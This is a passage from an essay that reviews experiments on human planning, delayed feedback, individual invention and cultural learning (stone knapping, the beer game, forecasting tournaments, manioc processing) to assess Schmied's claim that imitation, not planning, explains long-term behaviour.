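Two features of all these experiments limit what we can learn from them about long-term planning. The result of a choice comes within seconds or minutes, or by the next day for the ravens, and the experimenter supplies the goal. Participants don't have to decide what they want, remember it for ten years, or notice for themselves that their plan can no longer work. People could do well in all these experiments and still enter a career without planning to, because their friends did.

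In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who plan more in the laboratory also behave differently outside it. They gave 236 people a two-step task, then asked them eight times a day for a week what they desired at that moment and whether they gave in. The analysis covered 13,190 responses. When a desire conflicted with one of their personal goals, people acted on it 56% of the time.

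Participants' planning weight didn't predict how often they gave in to a desire. They were more likely to give in when the desire was stronger, and less likely when they felt it conflicted more with a goal. Brain measures of planning didn't predict giving in on their own either, and the few links found depended on how compulsive and impulsive a person was.

Dück and colleagues had expected people who planned more to resist temptation more often, because they should see the consequences more clearly. But someone can foresee that another hour in bed will make them late and stay there anyway. Though the result is compatible with people having a capacity to look ahead, it doesn't support the idea that those with more of it, as measured by the two-step task, are more likely to act on their goals from day to day, let alone over several years.

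## What people learn with no one to copy

A reader of Schmied's essay imagined being locked in a room with a deck of cards and the rules of solitaire, and was sure they would get better at the game. If so, people can learn at least some things with nobody to imitate or please. The reader wondered whether people can learn this way only when results come quickly and clearly. Schmied agreed, called this the core of his argument, and said anything else was intractable to learn.

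The player in the locked room gets some help from the rules, which somebody else wrote, but they only cover which moves are legal. A player who discovers that it helps to uncover the face-down cards early has learned something the rules don't include, and a few dozen games of a few minutes each may be enough to learn it.

How much Schmied concedes here depends on how much a person can achieve alone. One person can invent a method and improve it, but other people have to keep it in use after the inventor dies. Culture could therefore be essential to human achievement even if individuals had invented everything in it.

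### Making a knife out of glass

The Oldowan, a stone tool tradition that began about 2.6 million years ago, consists largely of sharp flakes that early humans struck off larger stones. In several experiments, beginners made better flakes when they could watch or talk to an expert, and some researchers concluded that people need to learn the technique from others. But nobody had tested people who got no help. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) ran that test with 28 adults in southwestern Germany and reported it in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*.

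Each participant spent up to four hours with a painted glass half-ball, a river cobble, a block of granite and a box. A rope held the box shut, and through a window the participant could see a slip of paper worth money. The experimenters said the study was about problem solving, called everything in the room an "object", and never mentioned cutting. They asked what participants knew about stone tools only at the end, so the question wouldn't give the idea away.

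Of the 28 participants, 25 didn't know how people make stone tools. All 25 tried at least one of the known techniques, such as hitting the glass with the cobble or banging it against the granite. Without any help, 22 of them made a cutting tool and used it on the rope. The experimenters offered to lend a ready-made glass blade to anyone who had made no tool after two hours, and one more participant made and used a tool after borrowing it.

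The figure of 22 is more informative than 25. Snyder and colleagues counted an action as possible toolmaking if it could have broken the glass, whatever the participant intended, so someone just knocking things together would have counted too. A person who cut the rope with a shard had at least realised that the shard would cut.

Few participants thought of this immediately. On average, they tried about 12 other things, such as pounding the rope with the cobble or untwisting its fibres with their fingers, before doing anything that could have produced a tool. Only three of the 28 used a cutting tool the first time they opened the box. The experimenters also narrowed the search by resetting the box whenever someone opened it another way and asking them not to use that solution again. Even so, participants broke off their first sharp edge after 36 minutes on average.

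It isn't clear how much of this was planning. Someone using means-ends analysis would start from the rope, decide they needed something sharp, and look for a way to make it. Someone else might break the glass by accident while hammering, notice the edge, and only then think of the rope. Both would have invented a method, but the second person would have needed less planning.

Participants also knew things that could have helped. Of the 25, 22 had seen stone tools before, but not how people make them, and one had heard of them. The other two knew nothing about stone tools, yet they made their first cutting tools after 21 and 23 minutes, so familiarity with stone tools wasn't necessary. But these two had also grown up with knives and scissors, and probably knew that broken glass cuts. The half-balls were also easy to break into flakes, and the participants' flakes differed from Oldowan ones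 in ways typical of beginners. The experiment doesn't show that people working alone would ever match expert Oldowan toolmakers.

Snyder and colleagues answer part of this objection with an experiment in which untrained orangutans discovered one of the techniques, banging a stone against a hard surface. That technique, at least, doesn't depend on human culture even indirectly. Chimpanzees in a similar experiment made no flakes.

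### Children and apes

Young children have had less time than adults to pick up useful knowledge, and they are bad at inventing tools. In 2011, the psychologist Sarah Beck and colleagues gave children a straight pipe cleaner and a tall tube with a small bucket at the bottom. Few children under five thought of bending the pipe cleaner into a hook to lift the bucket out. Most made a hook easily after an adult had shown them one, so they had the dexterity but hadn't thought of the idea. Older children do better, but this could be because they have become better at solving problems or because they have had more years to see how hooks are used.

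Comparing small children with apes can also show what people can do before culture has taught them much. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They were testing two explanations of human abilities. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should do better at everything. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and most of their other distinctive abilities develop through these skills. In that case, children of this age should handle objects about as well as apes do but already be far better at dealing with people.

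The results fit the cultural intelligence hypothesis. In tasks about objects, such as tracking a hidden reward while the experimenter moved it, children and chimpanzees were right about 68% of the time and orangutans about 59%. In tasks about people, such as copying a solution or understanding a hint about where a reward was, the children were right about 74% of the time and the apes 33 to 36%.

However, the children did better than both kinds of ape on three of the object tasks, which required them to work out cause and effect before they touched or chose anything. The chimpanzees did better at using a stick to reach a reward. This difference is relevant to planning because small children may already be somewhat better than apes at thinking before acting, although these tasks required only a single judgement about something in front of them.

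In *Social agency*, Schmied lists the cultural intelligence hypothesis among the precursors of his own view. It would support him most if a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. Herrmann and colleagues include this claim in their hypothesis, but they couldn't test it. Children's brains continue to mature after the age of two and a half, so the later gap between humans and chimpanzees needn't come entirely from culture. None of their 16 tasks involved a plan of several steps. The apes may also have been at a disadvantage in the social tasks, because they had to read the signals of another species.

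The children's results make it more likely that the adults with the glass half-balls owed a good deal to their upbringing. They knew that sharp edges cut rope, and perhaps years of school had taught them to keep trying when a problem seemed hopeless. But no one had taught them to open a box by breaking a paperweight. They had to combine what they knew in a way that was new to them, or at least recognise a useful accident.

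### Getting better alone

Once someone has a method that works, practice can improve it. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (Zwirner and Thornton, 2015), 190 people made baskets to carry as much dry rice as possible over five metres. They had five minutes per basket and 13 materials, including string, newspaper, bubble wrap and drinking straws. Ten people worked alone and made six baskets each, with one or two of their own earlier baskets in view. The others worked in chains of six, with each person making one basket. Depending on the chain, people could inspect earlier members' baskets, watch those members work, or get spoken advice from them.

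All ten people who worked alone ended with a basket that carried more rice than their first. So did eight of the ten chains that inspected baskets, eight of ten that watched, and seven of ten that received advice. The amount of rice carried didn't differ significantly between the four groups. One person with six attempts seems to have improved about as much as a chain of six people with one attempt each. But each group had only ten people or chains, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

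Advice did make the baskets stronger. Excluding the first basket in each set of six, 15 of the 50 baskets that people made alone broke, compared with 1 of 50 in the chains with advice. Zwirner and Thornton suggest that advisers could point out weaknesses that show only in use. The chains with advice also produced six of the ten best final baskets, so they might have pulled ahead if the experiment had continued.

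Zwirner and Thornton credit much of the improvement to reasoning about cause and effect, but they didn't measure that reasoning. They found that people changed more of the materials when the previous basket had carried little rice. People might do this because they understood why the basket had failed, or because they followed the heuristic "if it went badly, try something else".

A record of one person solving the Tower of Hanoi gives a closer view of how a method improves. In 1979, Yuichiro Anzai and Herbert Simon published what a woman said aloud while she worked on the version with five discs for about 90 minutes, without any instruction. VanLehn (1989), in *Learning Events in the Acquisition of Three Skills*, went through the record line by line to find out when she first used each new rule. Her approach changed roughly as follows:

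1. She looked a few moves ahead. If one small disc was in the way, she moved it to the peg that she didn't need for the next move.
2. She set herself a first target, which was to get the second-largest disc onto the middle peg.
3. She turned this into a rule for any disc: find the largest disc blocking it, and move that one out of the way first.
4. She began to think in stacks. To move five discs to the third peg, she first had to move the top four to the second peg, which meant first moving the top three to the third peg, and so on.

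The last rule works for a tower of any height. With five discs, the solver works back through stacks of four, three and two to the smallest disc, which has to go to the third peg. The solver can make that move at once, and following the rule throughout takes 31 moves, the fewest possible. Nobody had taught the woman this rule, and she kept looking for better ones after she could solve the puzzle.

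Her progress was gradual, rather than a series of sudden insights that she then applied everywhere. VanLehn found that people in the three tasks he studied discovered a new rule about once every half hour, and usually missed several chances to use it before they used it regularly. They discovered most new rules when they were stuck, but some when they had no visible difficulty.

The woman's rules resemble means-ends analysis, but they do not prove that she had a general planner, because researchers disagree about whether she needed such a procedure to begin with. Ruiz and Newell note that earlier explanations assumed the solver already knew means-ends analysis and used it to find the better strategies. Neither VanLehn's model nor their own makes this assumption. The record is therefore consistent with her applying a general method to a new puzzle or building a method for this puzzle out of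 simpler pieces. She was also an adult, and other people may have taught her to divide a large problem into smaller ones.

In all these cases, as in solitaire and in He and Lieder's maze task, people could see within minutes whether an idea had worked. The results confirm that individuals can discover and refine methods by themselves, but Schmied already accepts this for tasks with fast feedback.

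### Keeping a good method

For *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues recruited 3,450 people online and divided them into 20 populations of 12 generations to study how methods discovered by individuals survive in later generations.

Participants saw six images in a row and had to put them into a hidden order. They could pick any two images to compare, and the images swapped places if they were in the wrong order. Participants scored higher the fewer comparisons they needed, up to a theoretical maximum of 1. The first generation worked alone. In half the populations, later participants could see how well members of the previous generation had scored and choose up to three of them to learn from. In the other half, they couldn't see the scores, so they might learn from anybody. Everyone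 had an incentive to improve on the method they had seen and to explain their own clearly.

Two methods were much more common than the others. Both are known to computer scientists:

- *Selection sort* compares the first position with each of the other five, which brings the right image to the front. It then does the same for the second position, the third and so on. This always takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 comparisons, whatever the starting order.
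- *Gnome sort* compares neighbours from left to right. After a swap, it follows the image that moved left and compares it with its next neighbour on that side, until a pair stays put. It then continues from where it had left off.

Suppose only the third and fourth images are in the wrong order. Someone using gnome sort compares the first pair, the second pair and then the third pair, which they swap. They check the second pair again, find nothing to change, and finish with the fourth and fifth pairs. This takes six comparisons instead of 15. If every starting order is equally likely, gnome sort needs about 11 comparisons on average. But each step depends on the result of the last comparison, so the user has to remember where they were.

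The populations that could choose their teachers did best:

| How people learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alone (first generation) | 0.33 |
| From teachers whose scores they couldn't see (generations 9–12) | 0.433 |
| From teachers they chose by score (generations 9–12) | 0.514 |

People who worked alone also had less practice than a whole population accumulated, so Thompson and colleagues gave another group of solitary learners 52 trials, the same number that four successive generations would complete. These learners did better than the populations with hidden scores but worse than the populations that chose their teachers. A person with enough time can apparently outdo a group whose members learn from each other indiscriminately, at least in a task like this one.

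The difficulty of inventing gnome sort doesn't fully explain these results. It was almost as common as selection sort in the first generation, when 20 of the 150 people used gnome sort and 26 used selection sort. (Some of them may have come across one of the methods in a computing class.) But in the populations with hidden scores, gnome sort often died out, and selection sort led in nine of ten by the last few generations. In the populations where people could choose their teachers, gnome sort led in eight of ten, and more than half of all participants used it in the last two generations.

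Gnome sort was harder to explain and learn. About 65% of the people who learned from a high scorer didn't become high scorers. Choosing a good teacher gives many more people the chance to try the method, though it's no easier to learn. Suppose a third of a high scorer's pupils succeed and one teacher in ten is a high scorer. Then one pupil in 30 acquires the skill this way if pupils get their teachers at random, compared with one in three if they all choose a high scorer.

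This supports the step in Schmied's argument in which cultures keep routines that happened to succeed. But imitation reliably preserved the best method only when people could see who was doing well, and the experimenters made this easy by displaying a score. Someone who wants to copy a successful founder or doctor has no such score, and can't easily tell whether that person succeeded because of good choices, rich parents or luck.

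But individuals also played a larger part in the experiment than they do in Schmied's account. Someone had to work out gnome sort before anyone could copy it, and about one in eight solitary learners worked it out or already knew it. Those who learned it from a teacher had to apply it to image orders they had never seen, making a different series of comparisons each time, so repeating the teacher's exact moves wouldn't have worked. How well people understand what they copy is a separate question.

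### When copying isn't enough

Stone tools also show that the importance of teaching depends on the method. Snyder and colleagues' participants could break off a sharp flake without being shown how. In *Teaching to make stone tools* (Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera, 2017), an expert showed 30 beginners a more systematic technique, in which the toolmaker turns the stone over after each flake and strikes the scar that flake left. Ten beginners could only watch and copy, ten also got help through gestures, and ten got spoken explanations.

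All three groups made about the same number of flakes, between 341 and 357. But the group that only watched made 13 flakes with the new technique, compared with 112 in the group with gestures and 229 in the group with speech. When the beginners went from working alongside the expert to working alone, the gesture group's share of flakes made with the technique fell from 59% to 5%, while the speech group's share fell from 80% to 53%. Most people in the gesture group seem to have followed the expert's movements without learning the technique well enough to use it alone.

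Lombao and colleagues had no group that worked without an expert, so their results don't show how many people would have invented the technique alone. The results suggest that discovering that stones produce flakes is much easier than learning to produce them efficiently, even with an expert in the room. Spoken instructions may also matter a great deal for plans, because it is hard to learn by watching why steps are done in a certain order.

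Even a clever person can't learn some things alone, because no individual sees enough evidence. Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022) created such a problem with imaginary gemstones in *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*. Participants had to decide which of eight labels applied to a gem, based on unreliable laboratory tests. A test came out positive 60% of the time if a label was correct and 30% if it was wrong. Each person saw only four results for each label.

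Four results often settle very little. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees two positive and two negative results should be only about 57% confident that the label is correct:

(0.6² × 0.4²) ÷ (0.6² × 0.4² + 0.3² × 0.7²) ≈ 0.57

If the same person could see 40 results, 24 of them positive, they should be more than 99.9% confident. In the experiment, collecting 40 results took ten generations, and each participant could see only their own four results and the final answers of people in the previous generation.

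Hardy and colleagues proved that a simple rule can combine everyone's evidence. You pick someone from the previous generation at random and compare their opinion with your own results. The better the two agree, the more likely you are to adopt the opinion. If you don't adopt it, you pick someone else. In a very large population where everyone does this, the share of people who hold an opinion equals the confidence that a perfect reasoner would have in it after seeing everyone's evidence. They tested the rule in two experiments, the first with 600 people, and found that it fitted a substantial part of what participants did.

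People in a culture can therefore share knowledge that none of them worked out, such as which plants are safe or which kinds of work usually pay. This helps Schmied, because a person who follows such advice can act sensibly without having reasoned much about it. But the rule works only if people also check what they hear against what they have seen. If everyone adopted the opinion of the first person they asked, the tenth generation would know no more than the first, because later test results would never affect what the group believed.

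## Why fast feedback matters, and what can replace it

The solitaire player in the locked room learns within minutes how a game went. Someone who takes up a profession may wait five years to learn whether it was a good choice, and by then will have done thousands of other things that could explain the result. Schmied's claim that rewards can't teach people long plans depends on this difference.

### Passing credit backwards

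Credit assignment is hard when a result comes late and follows many actions. A simple learner can still do it if the same sequence happens often enough. The creature of habit at the fork moved the value of each turn towards what the trip brought. On a longer path, a learner can instead move the value of each step towards the value of the next step, so credit for a reward gradually spreads back to the beginning.

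Suppose ten steps lead to a reward of 10, and the learning rate is 0.2 as before. The first run gives the last step a value of 2 and leaves the other nine at zero. On the second run, the ninth step rises to 0.4, which is 0.2 × 2. Credit moves back one step per run, so the first step stays at zero until the tenth run, when it rises to about a millionth of a point. Learning this way takes many repetitions, which a rat can get by running a maze for an afternoon but a person can't get by training as a doctor.

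A learner can speed this up by keeping a fading trace of its recent actions and crediting all of them when a reward arrives. If the trace fades by 10% with each new action, an action 50 steps back gets about half a percent as much credit as the latest one. Irrelevant actions taken just before the reward get far more, and over a delay of five years a trace like this would be useless.

### How many careers it would take

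Luck adds another difficulty, because a good strategy sometimes fails and a bad one sometimes works. Suppose one strategy is better than another by 0.2 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much results usually vary. In a game that people win about half the time, this is roughly the difference between winning 45% and 55% of games. By the usual standard in psychology, a test should detect a real difference 80% of the time and report one that doesn't exist only 5% of the time. The number of trials needed for each strategy is then:

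2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Comparing two strategies takes 784 trials in all.

| | Solitaire | Careers |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one trial | 10 minutes | 5 years |
| Time for 784 trials | 131 hours | 3,920 years |

A dedicated player could finish the solitaire games in a little over three weeks of full working days.

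People can choose a strategy without a statistician's standard of proof, by trying each one a few times and sticking with whichever did better. This would pick the better strategy only about 56% of the time after one try of each, and about 67% after ten. Larger differences are easier to detect, but even a difference of 0.8 standard deviations takes about 25 trials of each strategy, which for careers is 250 years. People can therefore learn from their own working lives that a choice was disastrous, but hardly ever that it was slightly worse than another.

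### Joining links

A defender of planning can reply that nobody needs to repeat a career to learn its value. With a world model, a person can combine facts learned separately to judge a plan before anyone has tried it.

Suppose a woman wants to open a bakery. She can find out in a day whether her bread is any good. Over a few Saturdays at a market stall, she learns that she can sell about 100 loaves a day at £2 more than the ingredients cost. From an estate agent and a wage table, she works out that a shop would cost £260 a day to run. She can now predict that the bakery would lose £60 a day. If two cafés would take another 40 loaves a day between them, it would make £20 a day instead. She has rejected one plan and found a better one without opening a shop, and none of the facts took her more than a few weeks to learn.

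With this method, errors add up along the chain. If each link is right 90% of the time and the links fail independently, every link in a chain of three will be right 73% of the time, and every link in a chain of ten only 35% of the time. To make the ten-link chain as reliable as the three-link one, each of its links would have to be right about 97% of the time.

A real plan can be more or less likely to succeed than this. The baker's chances improve if she notices when a link breaks and can replace it, for example by finding another café after one cancels. If she can repair half of all breaks, each link in effect holds 95% of the time and a chain of ten holds 60% of the time. Her chances fall if the links share a weakness. If people bought her bread only because the stall was a novelty, her forecasts for the shop and the cafés could both be wrong. The calculation also leaves out any link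 she hasn't thought of, such as a planning rule that forbids ovens in that street.

This makes long-term planning possible but fragile. A planner who carries out a ten-step plan blindly will usually fail, so most of the benefit of planning has to come from checking and replanning along the way, which requires some feedback before the end.

### Bridging the delay

Subgoals provide some of that feedback. A medical student who takes an exam every month gets 60 results in five years, and can use each one to change how she studies. But the exams only help her become a good doctor if doing well in them correlates with being good with patients. Otherwise she quickly and reliably learns to do the wrong thing. To choose a useful subgoal, she or the people who designed the course must therefore know something about what leads to the final goal.

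Memory can also link an action to a delayed effect. A learner that strengthens whatever it did last can't connect Monday's pill with Thursday's headache, but a person can remember the pill and ask whether it caused the headache. Most experiments on learning about causes present all the events within a few minutes, so participants can rely on working memory, as Willett and Rottman point out in *The Accuracy of Causal Learning over Long Timeframes*. In *The Accuracy of Causal Learning over 24 Days*, people used a smartphone to follow a possible cause and its effect for 24 days. They learned much the same as they did from 24 trials in quick succession.

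People can even tell two possible causes apart, such as two new medicines, when they see one case a day for several weeks, though Rottman found that they also make errors. Psychonomic Society's *What could possibly have caused this?* describes another phone study, which lasted 16 days and put the effect later in the day than the cause. The more than 200 participants tended to believe that an imaginary drug relieved an imaginary pain, although in some versions it made the pain worse. They seem to have filled in some of what they had to remember with what they expected.

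These experiments weaken the claim that people can't learn from delayed results. But the experimenters picked out the cause for their participants and repeated it many times. Memory lets people connect a cause to a delayed result, but it doesn't make up for having too few trials. Someone who wonders at 40 why their career has stalled has only one case to learn from, and no one has given them a list of possible causes.

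Other people's experience can make up for having too few trials of one's own. Trying 784 careers for five years each would take one person 3,920 years, but 784 people could do it in five years if somebody recorded the results. A school leaver who looks up what graduates of different courses earn is using thousands of trials that she could never have run herself. These records can mislead, because people choose their careers. If engineers earn more than actors, this may be partly because people who care about money become engineers. Even so, a rough comparison of thousands of people is usually better evidence than one vividly remembered case.

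### The beer game

People can fail to manage a delay even when they know about it. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied a board game that MIT developed to teach management students about systems that change over time. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer to the next player down the chain and order more from the next player up, while the factory brews its own. The beer arrives at least three weeks after a player orders it. Each week, players are charged $0.50 for every case in stock and $1 for every case they owe but can't deliver. They may not discuss their plans, and the team with the lowest total cost wins a small pot of money.

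Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the end. Only the retailer sees these purchases.

Sterman analysed 11 teams, with 44 players including students and senior executives. As the extra demand used up their stock, players ordered more and more beer. Their backlogs peaked at 35 cases on average. Then the beer they had ordered arrived, and their stock rose to an average peak of 40 cases. The factories' orders reached 32 cases a week on average, four times what customers were buying. The teams' costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used no more information than the players had.

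To find out what went wrong, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders. In simplified form, it is:

order = expected demand + *a* × (target − stock − *b* × beer already on order)

Here *a* measures how strongly the player reacts to a shortage, and *b* measures how much of the beer on order the player takes into account. Suppose a player expects to sell 8 cases and has a target of 17 cases, with 2 in stock and 30 on order, and *a* is 0.5. If *b* is 1, the player orders next to nothing, because plenty is coming. If *b* is 0, the player orders 15 or 16 cases, and will probably do the same next week.

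The average *b* was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players took account of more than two thirds of the beer on order. Sterman compares the typical player to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't arrived. One factory manager who ignored all the beer on order placed orders of up to 50 cases and was later left with 69 in stock.

All the players knew that deliveries took time, but they didn't fully use this fact when they placed orders. We would expect this from planners who simplify a problem to make it manageable and sometimes leave out a detail that matters. It doesn't look like copying, since the players had no example to copy. But the failure does limit how much the planner's reply can show, because a person who knows each link separately may still join them incorrectly.

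The players also misunderstood their results. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch what customers had ordered, most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, with peaks between 12 and 40 cases a week. Many were shocked that demand had been almost constant, and some didn't believe it. They had caused the swings themselves, but they blamed the customers, and many said they could do better with a better forecast. Sterman concludes that seeing the results may not be enough to improve, because people who misidentify the cause will work on the wrong thing.

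People made the same mistake even with full information and no time limit in an earlier experiment, where Sterman had them manage investment in a simulated economy alone. Most later experiments on such tasks also found that people did badly, particularly when their decisions had delayed or indirect effects.

Fu and Gonzalez report in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* that some researchers went further and came to believe that humans lack the "cognitive machinery" to deal with dynamic situations. Sterman's results can't support such a strong conclusion, because the teams had little chance to learn. One swing from shortage to surplus and back took about 21 weeks, and the game ended after about 36, so each team saw little more than one swing.

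### Where experience teaches

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when we can trust the intuitions of experienced people. Klein had studied firefighters and admired their judgement, while Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In their view, people develop skilled intuition only if the environment contains reliable cues to what will happen and they get enough practice with rapid, clear feedback.

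Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit meet both conditions, and could detect some dangerous infections before a blood test did. Stock pickers get plenty of practice and quick results but have hardly any reliable cues, because the price already reflects public information. People can still learn when luck plays a large part. Poker players, for example, improve because the better bet wins more often over many hands.

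The same person can meet the conditions in one part of a job and not in another. Kahneman and Klein note that psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get good feedback on their short-term judgements, but that the feedback from their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Their justified confidence in the short-term judgements can make them overconfident in the long-term ones, which they have never had a chance to learn. Someone who manages their weeks well may likewise be overconfident in their plans for the next ten years.

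Quick, clear feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from wicked ones, where it is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) quotes his example of a kind environment, weather forecasting. As an example of a wicked one, Kahneman and Klein retell his story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed good at sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected the people he had picked out, and their illness appeared to confirm his judgment.

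Major life decisions are wicked in a less dramatic way, because people only see the outcome of the option they chose. A lawyer who is content at 50 can't find out whether she would have been happier as a carpenter. If she advises her niece to study law, she is relying on one outcome with nothing to compare it to.

Firefighters show how people can use their capacity to plan once fast feedback has given them good ideas to work with. The commanders Klein studied usually thought of a single option, which they recognised as suitable from earlier fires. They then tested it by imagining carrying it out in the building in front of them, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem. Klein later devised a similar check for long projects, which he calls a premortem, in which members of a team imagine that their plan has failed disastrously and take two minutes to write down why. This can't replace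 real results, but it gets people to look for weaknesses while they can still fix them.

### Keeping score

Learning politics from experience looks hopeless. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-term forecasts from political and economic experts and found that the experts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein take this to mean that such forecasting is impossible. They argue that no one could have foreseen the history of the 20th century, because it would have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female.

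Tetlock later helped to show that people can learn to make shorter forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and border clashes, most of which would be settled within a year. The organisers scored every forecast by its squared error:

error = (forecast probability − outcome)²

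The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If seven out of ten similar events happen, someone who gave each a 90% chance has an average score of 0.25, while someone who gave each a 70% chance has 0.21. The first forecaster may remember being right seven times out of ten and feel pleased, but the score shows they were overconfident.

Tetlock and his colleagues found that the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, mostly kept their lead the following year, so luck can't explain it. About an hour of training in how to think about probabilities also made people more accurate.

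In everyday life, people rarely write down their predictions, and they remember them as more accurate than they were. In a forecasting tournament, they give probabilities for hundreds of questions instead of a few and later learn how far off they were, though they wait just as long for each answer. Someone can test the steps of a plan the same way, for example by writing down the chance of passing an exam in June or of getting a reply from an employer. But this method helps little in judging whether the whole plan was worth it, because that question comes up only once and nobody has defined what would settle it.

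### Manioc

Sometimes a result takes so long to appear that people can hardly learn its cause from ordinary experience. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's best-known example is manioc (cassava), a starchy root that feeds people in places where little else will grow. University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces his account from *The Secret of Our Success*. Bitter varieties release cyanide when eaten. A large dose causes vomiting and stomach trouble at once, but smaller doses over many years can cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs.

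The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape bitter manioc roots, grate them and wash them to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them into bread. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work. Henrich writes that peoples in the Americas who have long relied on bitter manioc show no sign of chronic poisoning.

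Henrich imagines a mother who decides to work out for herself which steps are necessary. She would probably conclude that they are meant to remove the bitter taste. Boiling does that and also prevents the immediate sickness, so she could drop the other steps, save hours every day and see her family thrive. When they fell ill years or decades later, she would have no reason to connect the illness with the bread. She could not learn from the neighbours either, since she would rarely have seen anyone with the disease. By Hogarth's standard this is a thoroughly wicked learning environment, because all the early feedback rewards the mistake.

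In the popular story, the Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the processing methods, and people there have suffered from cyanide poisoning ever since. Henrich uses manioc and other cases to argue that culture holds more knowledge than individuals can work out. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), which brought the argument to many readers interested in rationality, retells his stories of European explorers who starved in places full of food.

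Hoffman, in *Reason isn't magic*, replied that the manioc story doesn't support the usual conclusion. It isn't clear that Africans were worse off on balance, because nobody had compared the harm from the cyanide with the hours saved and the famines avoided. The farmers were also just trying to get by. A person might need a day's thought to find out which steps make manioc edible, and Hoffman asks why anyone making a serious effort to reason would stop there. It is unfair to compare that one day with centuries of trial and error. People who tell the story also chose it because the harm is so hard to notice, so it can't show how well reasoning works in general, and traditions can go wrong slowly too.

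Hoffman's strongest point is that one example picked for its difficulty can't show how often people should trust tradition over their own judgement. The argument about costs and benefits is reasonable but unproven, since Hoffman doesn't supply the missing figures either. Neither point affects Henrich's narrower claim that a mother in the Amazon could hardly have discovered the danger from her own experience. More thought wouldn't have helped her much without more evidence, such as a comparison of many families over many years or a way to measure cyanide.

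When Hoffman posted the essay on the forum LessWrong as Benquo (2019), a reader objected to Henrich's claim. The reader pointed out that people in one outbreak developed symptoms four to six hours after eating manioc, and argued that the danger can't be so hard to notice. People can notice the danger of badly prepared manioc, which probably explains how they learned that they had to treat the root at all. But Henrich had already said that boiling prevents the immediate symptoms, so the puzzle is why people do more than boil it.

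Mercier and Morin argue in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* that people can see that the hard work of grating, washing and boiling is worthwhile, because it removes most of the poison, and with it the bitterness and the sickness. The step with no visible health benefit is leaving the starch and fibre to rest, which takes time but hardly any effort. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each stage, whether resting changed the bread. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture, and that people often comment on how well a woman's bread turns out.

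If that is why Tukanoans let the mixture rest, they have always had fast feedback. They can taste within days whether they have done it properly, and the right taste happens to come with a health benefit that takes years to appear. So they don't need to know about the poison or trust their ancestors blindly.

A 1981 outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique also complicates the story about Africa. A commenter on Mercier and Morin's essay quotes Hans Rosling, the doctor who investigated it. According to Rosling, everyone in the area knew that manioc needed three days of processing. But the harvest had failed, the government was paying record prices for processed manioc, and poor farmers sold all they had and ate the roots straight from the field. They did this because they were hungry, not because they had lost the tradition or reasoned it away, which supports Hoffman's point that people sometimes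 accept a risk because the alternative is worse. Rosling could trace the cause because he saw many patients at once and could ask what had changed that year, whereas a single family had only its own illness as evidence.

Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans might like the sour bread only because they grew up with it. In that case, people could have started resting the mixture for no good reason, or because others did, and acquired the taste later. They suggest giving people from several cultures bread made with and without the resting step. If people who have never eaten manioc also prefer the rested bread, taste could have guided the practice from the start. If only people who grew up with the rested bread prefer it, Henrich's explanation becomes more plausible.

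## Whether people copy blindly or with understanding

In a family story told in many versions, a woman always cuts both ends off a joint of beef before roasting it, because her mother did. Her mother learned it from the grandmother, who explains that her roasting tin was too short. The woman copied the method faithfully without knowing what the cutting was for. If she had known, she would have cut the joint only when it didn't fit.

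Schmied uses copying to explain behaviour that looks planned. If people usually copy as this woman did, his explanation works, because she didn't need to know what the cutting achieved. But if people usually work out what someone is trying to achieve and how each step helps, copying already requires a goal and some knowledge of cause and effect, which are two of the things a planner needs. Imitation would then partly rely on the capacity it was meant to replace. Copying with understanding still isn't planning, since a person can fully understand a method without having compared it with any other.

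The dispute over manioc shows how hard it is to tell blind copying from copying with understanding once a tradition is established. Psychologists therefore watch people learning something new.

### Useless steps

In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, then used it to fetch the reward through a hole in the front. An opaque box hid what the stick did inside, but a transparent one revealed a barrier between the top hole and the reward, so the poking visibly achieved nothing. The chimpanzees copied the poking on the opaque box and mostly left it out on the transparent one, while the children copied it on both.

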